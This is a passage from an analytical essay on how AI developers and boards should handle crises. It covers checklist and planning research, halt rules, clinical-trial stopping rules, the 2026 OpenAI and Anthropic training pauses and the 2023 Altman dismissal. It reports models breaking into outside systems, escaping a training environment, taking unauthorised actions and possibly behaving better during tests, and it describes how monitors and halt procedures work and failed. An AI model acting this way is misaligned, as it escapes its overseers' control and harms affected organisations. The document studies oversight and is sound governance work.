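Cardiac arrests during surgery are a useful comparison for governance crises because they are common across a large hospital but rare for any one clinician. Medical Xpress (2013) describes how the surgeon Atul Gawande and his colleagues tested written checklists with 17 operating-room teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and technologists in 106 simulated crises. The researchers randomly assigned each team to handle half of its crises with checklists and half from memory. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of the participants said they would want the team to use one if a crisis occurred during their own operation.

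In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied more than 200,000 operations to see what happened when the province adopted a different kind of checklist, which staff complete at every operation. Hospitals introduced it between 2008 and 2010, as the provincial government prepared to publish how often each hospital used one.

| | Gawande's trial | Ontario study |
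|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the checklist | To guide a team through an emergency | To prevent mistakes in every operation |
| Setting | A simulated operating room | 101 working hospitals |
| Comparison | The same teams with and without checklists | The same hospitals before and after adoption |
| Main measure | Critical steps missed | Deaths in hospital or within 30 days |
| Result | 23% without checklists, 6% with them | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (could be chance) |

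The two results are compatible because Gawande's trial measured process and the Ontario study measured outcomes. Still, the Ontario figures were disappointing compared with an earlier international study of the World Health Organization's checklist, which reported that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, so the checklist may have reduced deaths there, but it almost certainly did not halve the death rate.

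Poor use of the checklist is one possible explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Urbach and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. They caution that selection probably explains much of that pattern, which could happen if staff tended to skip the list in the most urgent cases. The Hospitalist reported an editorial on the Ontario result by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014).

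Training may matter too. Most of the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. The earlier studies that found large benefits had mostly combined the checklist with training or a wider safety system. Those studies may also have overstated the benefit, because staff can work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them.

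Some Canadian supporters of the checklist rejected the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. They had a stake in the answer because they had helped to introduce the checklist, but others also believe that it works. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a plan for a later hospital study, says the international evidence that the WHO checklist reduces deaths is robust. The Ontario result is therefore better evidence against making a checklist compulsory and trusting the reported compliance figures than against checklists in general. An AI company whose executives certify their own use of a halt procedure could easily report 98 per cent compliance even if they often failed to follow it.

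Gawande's result may also be weaker outside a simulator. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial in which primary-care staff handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces, found that checklists made no significant difference. Staff failed to use an adrenaline auto-injector correctly in 76 per cent of cases, and a checklist that can remind them to give adrenaline is a poor way to teach them how the injector works.

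A checklist still helps a divided board remember what it has to do. Directors arguing at midnight can forget to confirm that every director received notice, that four of the seven are present or that somebody has prepared a message to the staff. Both sides need those things done if they want the decision to stand. The list won't help with the question that divides them, and the losing side may cite a missed step to argue that the vote was void. A procedure should therefore separate the steps required for a valid decision from those that are only reminders.

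It also matters who makes people use the list. In Gawande's trial a stand-in played the surgeon, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when the most powerful person in the room refuses to cooperate. A company secretary, who has no vote, could read the steps aloud to the directors. But a secretary whose job depends on the chief executive may hesitate to do so at a meeting called to dismiss that executive.

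### If-then plans

A crisis procedure links a trigger to a response. Psychologists have studied individual plans of this kind, which they call "implementation intentions". Someone who forms one sets a goal and also decides how they will respond if a particular situation arises. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that this creates a strong mental link between the situation and the response. Starting to act then takes less effort, which should help most when the person is busy or under strain.

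*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests involving more than 8,000 people and found that planning had an average effect of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome concerned thought, feeling or behaviour. At 0.27, the average person with a plan would do better than about 61 per cent of people without one.

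The effects were larger when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and badly wanted to reach the goal. A director who wants to keep the chief executive has little desire to carry out a plan to remove them. The board should therefore agree on the plan before anyone knows which side they will be on.

Boards decide as groups, and a few experiments have studied group decisions. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, asked 39 groups of three students to act as a city council committee. The students had to agree unanimously on how much to spend on a kindergarten in each of three rounds, as the news about the project got worse. Every group resolved to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions, but only some phrased this as an if-then plan to follow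 whenever they were about to decide. Those groups cut their spending after the bad news, while the others kept spending at a high level.

A second experiment, with 46 groups, gave weaker support. By the last round, groups with an if-then plan spent less than groups that had set no goal, but the difference between groups with a plan and groups with only a goal could have been due to chance.

A company that has spent weeks of computing time on a training run is tempted to continue it. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017) reports three experiments, two of them based on poker, in which people who planned to stop and deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick to a failing course. Like a process rule, such a plan sets when to reconsider and leaves the decision open. This evidence is encouraging for decisions about a halt, where the directors all want to avoid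 a disaster and disagree only about how likely it is.

In *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*, Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer studied groups of students who each knew facts that the others in their group did not. An if-then plan to review the information led to better decisions. This result is less encouraging for a leadership dispute, because the students had no reason to hide what they knew, whereas a director trying to win a vote may withhold an awkward fact.

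*Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups* (2020), by the same three researchers, studied a situation closer to that of a divided board. In the experiment, 134 students played managers of an airline that belonged to an alliance. Charging the standard price was best for both airlines together, but each manager could earn more by offering a discount. Students who had planned, as "we", to maximise the alliance's earnings cooperated more with other alliance members than students with different plans did, but no more with outsiders. If a director's "we" means the three colleagues who want the chief executive gone, a collective plan could strengthen that faction instead of the board. However, the students were anonymous and did not learn the other players' choices during the experiment, while directors usually know one another and have to keep working together.

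If-then plans can also lead to mistakes. *More than planned* (Bieleke et al., 2018) found that people gave the planned response in situations similar to the one they had planned for, which did harm when the situation called for something else. In the airline experiment, by contrast, a plan to cooperate had no effect on a similar investment game that the students had not planned for. Differences between the tasks may explain the different results, but a company can't be sure in advance which error its staff will make. Officers with a well-practised halt plan might stop a run over a harmless fault that resembles a break-out, or fail to apply the plan to an unfamiliar kind of break-out. A short, needless halt does less harm than a missed break-out, so the trigger for a halt should be broad.

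All of these results warrant some caution because Peter Gollwitzer, who introduced the idea of implementation intentions, co-wrote both large reviews and all three group studies. Replications by researchers unconnected to him would be stronger evidence. In addition, most of the group experiments used students who had little to lose.

### Rehearsal

The finding that rehearsed plans work better suggests that a board should practise its crisis procedure as well as adopt it. Hospitals already rehearse for crises. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings*, a systematic review, includes four studies of training for operating-room crises, in settings that included a navy ship and an operation with a surgical robot still attached to the patient. Three of the four assessed only technical skills, so they offer little evidence on how people share information or settle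 disagreements. Only one checked whether the training had lasted, and it did so after five months. That is a serious gap, because *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* reports that essential skills and knowledge often fade. A board that rehearses only when it adopts the procedure may not remember it two years later.

A company can rehearse more cheaply with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through what they would do in an invented crisis. The exercise would reveal some faults regardless of what the directors think of each other. If the invented company had run an unannounced exercise on a Friday evening, it would have learned that it couldn't reach two of its seven directors, a problem that the same exercise on a Tuesday afternoon might have missed.

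Rehearsing a leadership dispute is harder, because people who agree in real life will tend to agree in the exercise too. The organiser can give directors opposing roles and private information, then see whether both sides accept the same vote as valid. But nobody's job is at stake, so people may be more reasonable than in a real dispute. A chief executive who takes part also learns how the board would go about a dismissal.

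Klein's "premortem" avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to play a role. Members of a team describe a plan, imagine that it has ended in disaster, and take two minutes to write down why. Each person then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method because people think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain, and because doubts tend to go unspoken once an organisation has committed to a plan. Before adopting a procedure for removing a chief executive, directors could imagine that it has led to two people claiming to run the company, and write down how that happened.

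## Stopping work for safety: who may call a halt and who may end it

A board can prepare more fully for a halt than for a fight over the chief executive, and the halts of 2026 give it several examples. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training themselves, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. It is fairly clear what stopped in each case, but much less clear who made the decisions at the two companies and how much evidence they needed before restarting.

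### The parts of a halt rule

Like any crisis procedure, a halt rule needs a trigger, a decision-maker and a default. It also needs a scope (which work stops), a duration (how long the halt lasts before someone must renew or end it) and a restart condition.

The trigger for a halt can be an event, such as a model contacting an outside system, or a test result showing that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff can recognise an event more easily, but by then the model has exceeded its limits. A test result can give earlier warning, but people may argue for weeks about what it means. A careful company would use both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a lower threshold for reporting a dangerous ability than for halting work, so that the people in charge have time to prepare.

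A halt can cover too little or too much. If the invented company stops only the run that set off the alarm, twenty other runs may continue in the same faulty environment. Stopping everything would also stop the safety research it needs to understand the fault. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares the rules for stopping escalators, chemical plants, trains and AI systems, and warns that stopping AI agents at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

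Stopping work can also cause harm. Operators who shut down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak they feared, so they have to shut it down in a set order. Stopping a training run is technically simple by comparison, but abruptly stopping an agent halfway through repairing a customer's database can do damage. A halt rule for models in use should therefore define a safe stopping point.

Perez also examined how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different developers coded about 1,400 incidents from a public database. Perez kept 1,213 for analysis, and in roughly 80 per cent of those nobody stopped the system. In cases of deepfakes and fraud, somebody often had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority, while in cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the means were usually missing. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high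 as a general estimate, because a system stopped early may never do enough harm to enter the database. The difference between the two groups is more useful, since an AI developer has to give its safety officer both the authority and the technical means to stop a run.

### Letting anyone start a short halt

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, and longer halts need more senior approval. The case for this is that the engineer who finds a problem knows more about it than anyone who could approve a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the scheme for a government project, but a company could adopt most of it.

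The staff member contacts one designated person, who carries out the instruction to halt. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever holds it has no contact with the model, in case the model has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. Within an hour, the staff member sends a justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior government official hear of it within several more hours. The board can extend or end the halt, and the technical team must present a safety case before training resumes.

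Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord that stops it, and to airlines, which after several fatal accidents in the 1970s began training junior crew to challenge their captains. Stop-work programmes in construction are a weaker precedent. The closest legal right lets American workers refuse their own dangerous tasks, but not stop everyone else's work.

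Giving everyone the power to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. They would have risked very little by pressing it, whereas an engineer who stops a training run has to face the colleagues whose work she has interrupted. A company should therefore allow everyone to call a halt, but require the safety officer on duty to decide whether to halt work whenever the trigger occurs.

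Staff could also call too many halts. If 500 employees each called one needless one-hour halt a year, a year-long run would lose about three weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries about saboteurs, and offers an alternative in which staff may only request a halt and a compliance team must respond quickly. That protects the project from sabotage but could be too slow if the danger develops within minutes. Limiting each halt to an hour seems the better protection, at least until a company has evidence that people are abusing the power.

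The proposal has a flaw that would matter at a company. Read literally, a rule that requires senior approval for a longer halt lets work resume when no senior person can be reached. The rule should instead require a senior person to decide, and keep the run stopped until they do. In the invented company, an engineer might stop the run for an hour, the safety officer for a day and the head of safety for a week, with the board deciding on anything longer. The rule could require the board to meet within the week so that a halt doesn't continue just because the directors are busy.

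### What clinical trials do differently

Clinical trials have used stopping rules for decades. In many large drug trials, the doctors treating the patients don't know who is receiving the drug. A committee of independent clinicians and statisticians sees the results for each group at planned intervals and advises the trial's sponsor whether to continue. Before the trial begins, its organisers set down how strong the evidence must be to justify stopping early.

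Those thresholds have to allow for repeated looks at the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee stops the trial whenever chance would produce so large a difference between the groups less than 5 per cent of the time. It will stop wrongly 5 per cent of the time if it looks once, but about 14 per cent of the time if it looks five times at even intervals. A common solution, the O'Brien-Fleming rule, keeps the overall risk of stopping wrongly at 5 per cent by requiring far stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the committee can stop at the first only if chance would produce so large a difference in no more than about one in 200,000 trials. The limit is about one in 800 at the second look and one in 24 at the last.

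An AI developer that tests a model against the same threshold every week risks a false alarm each time. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the response to real dangers. Clinical trials have the same problem, and often deal with it by requiring less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone treatment in 16,608 women, shows how such a rule works in practice. In 2000 and 2001 the committee instructed the organisers to tell participants about early signs of an increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but the trial continued because the balance of benefit and harm was still uncertain. In May 2002 the committee recommended stopping because the breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm and a combined index also suggested that the risks exceeded the benefits. The sponsor stopped the treatment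 that summer, about three years early.

In a sister trial of oestrogen alone, the results crossed no stopping threshold and the committee could not agree on what to do. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, ended the treatment in 2004. Even in medicine, then, thresholds are only a guide to the decision.

AI developers could benefit from copying the separation between the people who run the work and the people who judge the results. At most developers, the team that wants to continue training sees the evidence first and explains it to everyone else. A monitoring committee of outsiders with direct access to test results would be harder to mislead. It would also be slow, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue developing a model or restart work after a halt than to responding to a sudden alarm. A better model for sudden events is the first trials of a drug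 in humans, where the protocol may require staff to stop giving the drug after a single serious reaction.

### What the companies' own rules provide

A safety framework is the obvious place for a halt rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compared twelve developers on 65 criteria and scored them between 8 and 35 per cent. The developers generally did not specify a level of ability at which they would pause development.

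OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a capability level at which the company commits to stop development, but only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI therefore writes its own condition for restarting. Read literally, the framework lets the company end the halt by specifying safeguards it has not yet built, although it separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

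Under the same framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. This arrangement is reasonable for a test result that people can discuss for a few days, but an alarm on a Friday evening needs a quicker one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, refers to a separate response plan for detecting, assessing and containing incidents. The framework itself doesn't say who may order a halt or under what conditions work may restart. The response plan may cover both, but outsiders haven't seen it and so can't hold OpenAI to its terms.

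Perez compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. This is a serious gap because a promise not to develop or release a dangerous model doesn't cover what an engineer should do when a running model misbehaves.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale partly explains who can stop a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of an international AI standards committee, a specialist team studies each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case and may delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety and security. On this description, Anthropic may stop a release after a bad result but doesn't have to.

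Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgement on whether a risk assessment, and the plan based on it, is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both explicitly approve the risk report.

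Requiring extra approval makes sense when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that "our rivals are doing it anyway", since that is the easiest excuse in a race. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would prefer to avoid the extra approval, may well be the ones who judge whether the case relies on it that heavily. Sharma also asks how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. If the two officers disagree with each other, the safest rule would be to delay the release.

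Sharma's most practical suggestion is that, before a board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, computing bills and customer contracts. A company that would run out of money during a halt is unlikely to order one, whatever its policy. Anthropic has already softened an earlier commitment to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted.

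### OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had a critical level of cyber ability. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

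OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That halt had ended by 18 August, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. *Pacing our model development* emphasised that other research, training and customer products continued.

The Astra decision is the best example from that summer of deciding in advance. The threshold had existed for more than a year, and OpenAI acted on it while the evidence was still uncertain. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met the critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

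It is harder to establish whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for a halt to further development, but some Astra training and testing continued under the new security requirements while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI could reply that the halt was only meant to last until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it was doing so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework. Outsiders have little chance of telling whether a company kept a rule that it interpreted, applied and rewrote in the same month.

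The two-week halt is even harder to match to a trigger. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In remarks to the reporter Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman gave the further reason that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably behave as intended. These reasons may all be true, but they imply different conditions for restarting. Better network security would deal with a break-in but would not make a misaligned model behave as intended.

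OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout and don't identify who ordered any of these halts. For Astra, the framework implies that the company's leadership made the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The two-week halt seems to have been discretionary. Nobody inside OpenAI appears to have disputed either decision, so neither halt tested what would happen if the chief executive wanted to continue and the safety staff did not.

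### The 30-minute rule and its test in September

On 18 August OpenAI also described a rule for alarms. Automated monitors watch the model's actions and the reasoning it writes out, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful monitors. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

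The rule is well designed in one important respect, which is that it puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to continue. That team has to show that the alarm is false. The rule applies to reinforcement learning and to tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

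The two 30-minute periods are separate, so nearly an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a halt. OpenAI's wording leaves the decision to pause to people, which makes the rule less firm than news reports suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described an automatic pause at the end of the second period. The rule also doesn't specify which of the three teams decides if they disagree.

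The test came on Sunday 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Step | What the August rule called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, or pause | Someone acknowledged the alert after 3 minutes |
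| Stop | By the end of those 30 minutes | The automatic stop failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later |

If this was a highest-priority alert, as seems likely, the run should have stopped within 45 minutes of the escape. It stopped about two hours after that deadline.

Detection and the call to a person both worked, but the failure came between acknowledging the alert and stopping the run. Perhaps the person who acknowledged it assumed that the automatic stop had worked, though the published timeline doesn't settle this. If so, the automatic stop made the response slower than it would have been under a rule that relied on people alone. Acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it, so a better rule would require that person to confirm within five minutes that the run has stopped, and to stop it by hand if it hasn't.

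OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models and using them with tools. The starting date is uncertain. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days of suspension up to 1 October, which would put the start on the day of the escape. They could both be right if OpenAI stopped some work at once and the rest on the Friday. If most of the work continued until the Friday, OpenAI took five days to extend the halt from one run to all the runs that might share the same weakness.

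OpenAI has since changed the procedure, and on 18 November it published an account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and models stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. Both are clear improvements on September. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and in September the equipment was slow to stop partly because nobody gave an effective order for two and a half hours. Regular, unannounced drills that measure the time from alert to stop would be a better test.

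### Anthropic's halt and the charge of improvisation

Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, reported in late July, in which its models took unauthorised actions. It disclosed the halt only around the start of September. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own halt had probably begun by then, because several weeks could hardly fit between 19 August and the disclosure.

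Anthropic may have meant only that its newest safeguards were adequate. But readers in August would have concluded that it did not need a halt, when it was in the middle of one or had just finished one. A halt rule should therefore cover what the company may say in public during a halt.

Anthropic also built an automatic monitor that blocks any action resembling an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Under OpenAI's August rule, by contrast, people investigated first and stopped the work if they remained unsure. Stopping first is safer when a model can do harm in minutes, and little is lost by ending one task. But staff may get used to tasks ending for no good reason and begin restarting them without checking why they ended.

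Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the halts were a good first step but criticised "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify across all the leading developers, and wanted companies to use the time to put preventive controls in place.

This criticism is largely fair. OpenAI's work on Astra slowed because of a threshold set in advance, but neither company had announced beforehand that a break-in would lead to two weeks, or several weeks, without certain kinds of training, and outsiders could not check what had stopped. Adler's standard would not have prevented the failure of 20 September, because OpenAI had already published a fairly predictable rule and the equipment for carrying it out did not work. A company also needs some discretion to order a halt that its rules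 don't require. Discretion is more dangerous at the end of a halt, when the people deciding have weeks of lost work to recover.

### A halt ordered by the US government

Anthropic had already been forced to halt access to its models. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those among its own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

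The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but did not publish a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

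This halt affected all users, although the order was aimed at only some of them, because Anthropic had no way to separate the two groups in the time available. A developer can't predict what a government will order, but it can prepare to withdraw a model by country, customer or type of use, so that it has options besides leaving the model on for everyone or turning it off for everyone.

The halt ended in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 30 June and made it available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Perez considers this the kind of structured reopening that existing rules on stopping AI barely address. But it came out of a negotiation, and when the halt began there was no published rule that such a filter would be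 enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration can stop a clinical trial by telephone, but it must identify the studies affected, briefly explain why and provide a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered all the problems, the agency has 30 days to respond, and the trial cannot resume until the agency allows it. The regulator can therefore act quickly in an emergency, and the company knows what it has to answer. The executive order on AI signed a week before the June directive created no similar process. It did not specify who could order a halt, and it expressly did not authorise compulsory approval before release.

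### Deciding when to restart

People who write halt rules tend to focus on the stop itself. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation could resume. Accounts by Perez, OpenAI, Nolan, TechSpot and Reuters show that the halts of 2026 ended in different ways.

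| Halt | Work that stopped | What came before the restart | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June | All access to two Anthropic models | A filter against the demonstrated method | 19 days |
| OpenAI, July | Running leading models with code or internet tools in research clusters | A review of each task | Varied by task |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
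| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | New safeguards, but no clear restart condition | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Fixes and tests of the defences | 6 or 11 days |

OpenAI's September halt had the clearest restart condition of any halt the companies chose themselves. Work would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that its fixes worked and had completed further adversarial tests of its defences. OpenAI would not resume training the model that had escaped, but would start a new run with improved alignment. This matters because a team that hopes to recover weeks of work on a model has a strong reason to judge it safe.

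Reuters reported that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, the company fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The search was worthwhile because it found new flaws, but it is unclear how many remained.

A restart condition can use a simple estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together they have found 14 different flaws, so about one remains. If only 3 flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 and about 21 remain. Flaws that are hard for both teams to find make the estimate too low, so a small overlap is a good reason to keep searching, but a large one is only mildly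 reassuring.

A clean test record does not rule out later failures. If a model completes 300 independent test runs without exceeding its limits, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). A developer doing thousands of runs a day would expect dozens of failures at that rate. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that models may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case even 3,000 clean runs would be weak evidence.

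Restarting in stages limits the harm if the decision to restart is wrong. After the July incident OpenAI examined its research tasks one at a time, and in August it prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments. Other companies should also put safety work first. Researchers can then study the problem while the riskiest work is still stopped, which removes the argument that a halt is holding back safety research.

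Whoever judges the evidence needs expertise as well as independence from the launch. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board of technical experts decide, and that it need more than a simple majority to pass a model through major checkpoints. A company's directors may lack the expertise and have to depend on the research team's account, but they could ask an outside evaluator to examine the evidence first. Outside evaluators have to check the repairs as well as the original faults. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but according to Reuters, METR and Redwood had not verified this.

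Whoever called the halt should also have a chance to object before it ends. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for technical disagreements as a model. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the objector can appeal. Under this procedure, the chief executive in the invented company could not have restarted the run simply by overruling the head of safety. The run would stay stopped during the review, so the panel would need a deadline of a few days to prevent an objection from extending the halt indefinitely.

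OpenAI disclosed its October restart on the 23rd, 22 days after training resumed. Until then, outsiders who relied on the company's last announcement would have believed that its most advanced training was still suspended, and nobody could question the evidence for restarting. A company that announces a halt and the condition for ending it should announce the restart on the day it happens, along with the evidence that it has met the condition.

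## Removing a chief executive when the removal is disputed

A board that wrongly dismisses or keeps a chief executive may do irreparable damage, whereas a company can usually restart a training run it halted by mistake. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday the company had decided to rehire him. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

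Outsiders know the details of Altman's dismissal mainly because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. The outcome did not depend on whether Altman deserved to lose his job. Witnesses described the dismissal under oath, but years later and in answer to lawyers with opposing aims. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, while OpenAI's lawyer asked questions that made the directors look careless.

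### How the directors reached their decision

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

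Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever collected evidence against Sam Altman for about a year. In sworn answers published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least that long but hadn't planned it, because it wasn't feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

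The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email. He sent nothing to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions disappear.

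Nobody seems to have tested the memo's claims before the vote. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people it named, and did not recall any director suggesting that he do so. One allegation was that Altman had misled colleagues about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. At the time Sutskever thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realised that he had only Murati's account of it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) summarises Toner's testimony that the board heard neither Altman's nor Brockman's side, did not pull their personnel files and took no advice from investors or customers.

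Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Four is the smallest possible majority of six, so any one of them could have stopped the removal by changing their mind. Without a meeting, all six directors would normally have had to sign, and public accounts don't explain whether the four held a meeting or relied on some other rule. A company should settle what procedure its board must follow before it dismisses its chief executive.

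### From Friday to Tuesday

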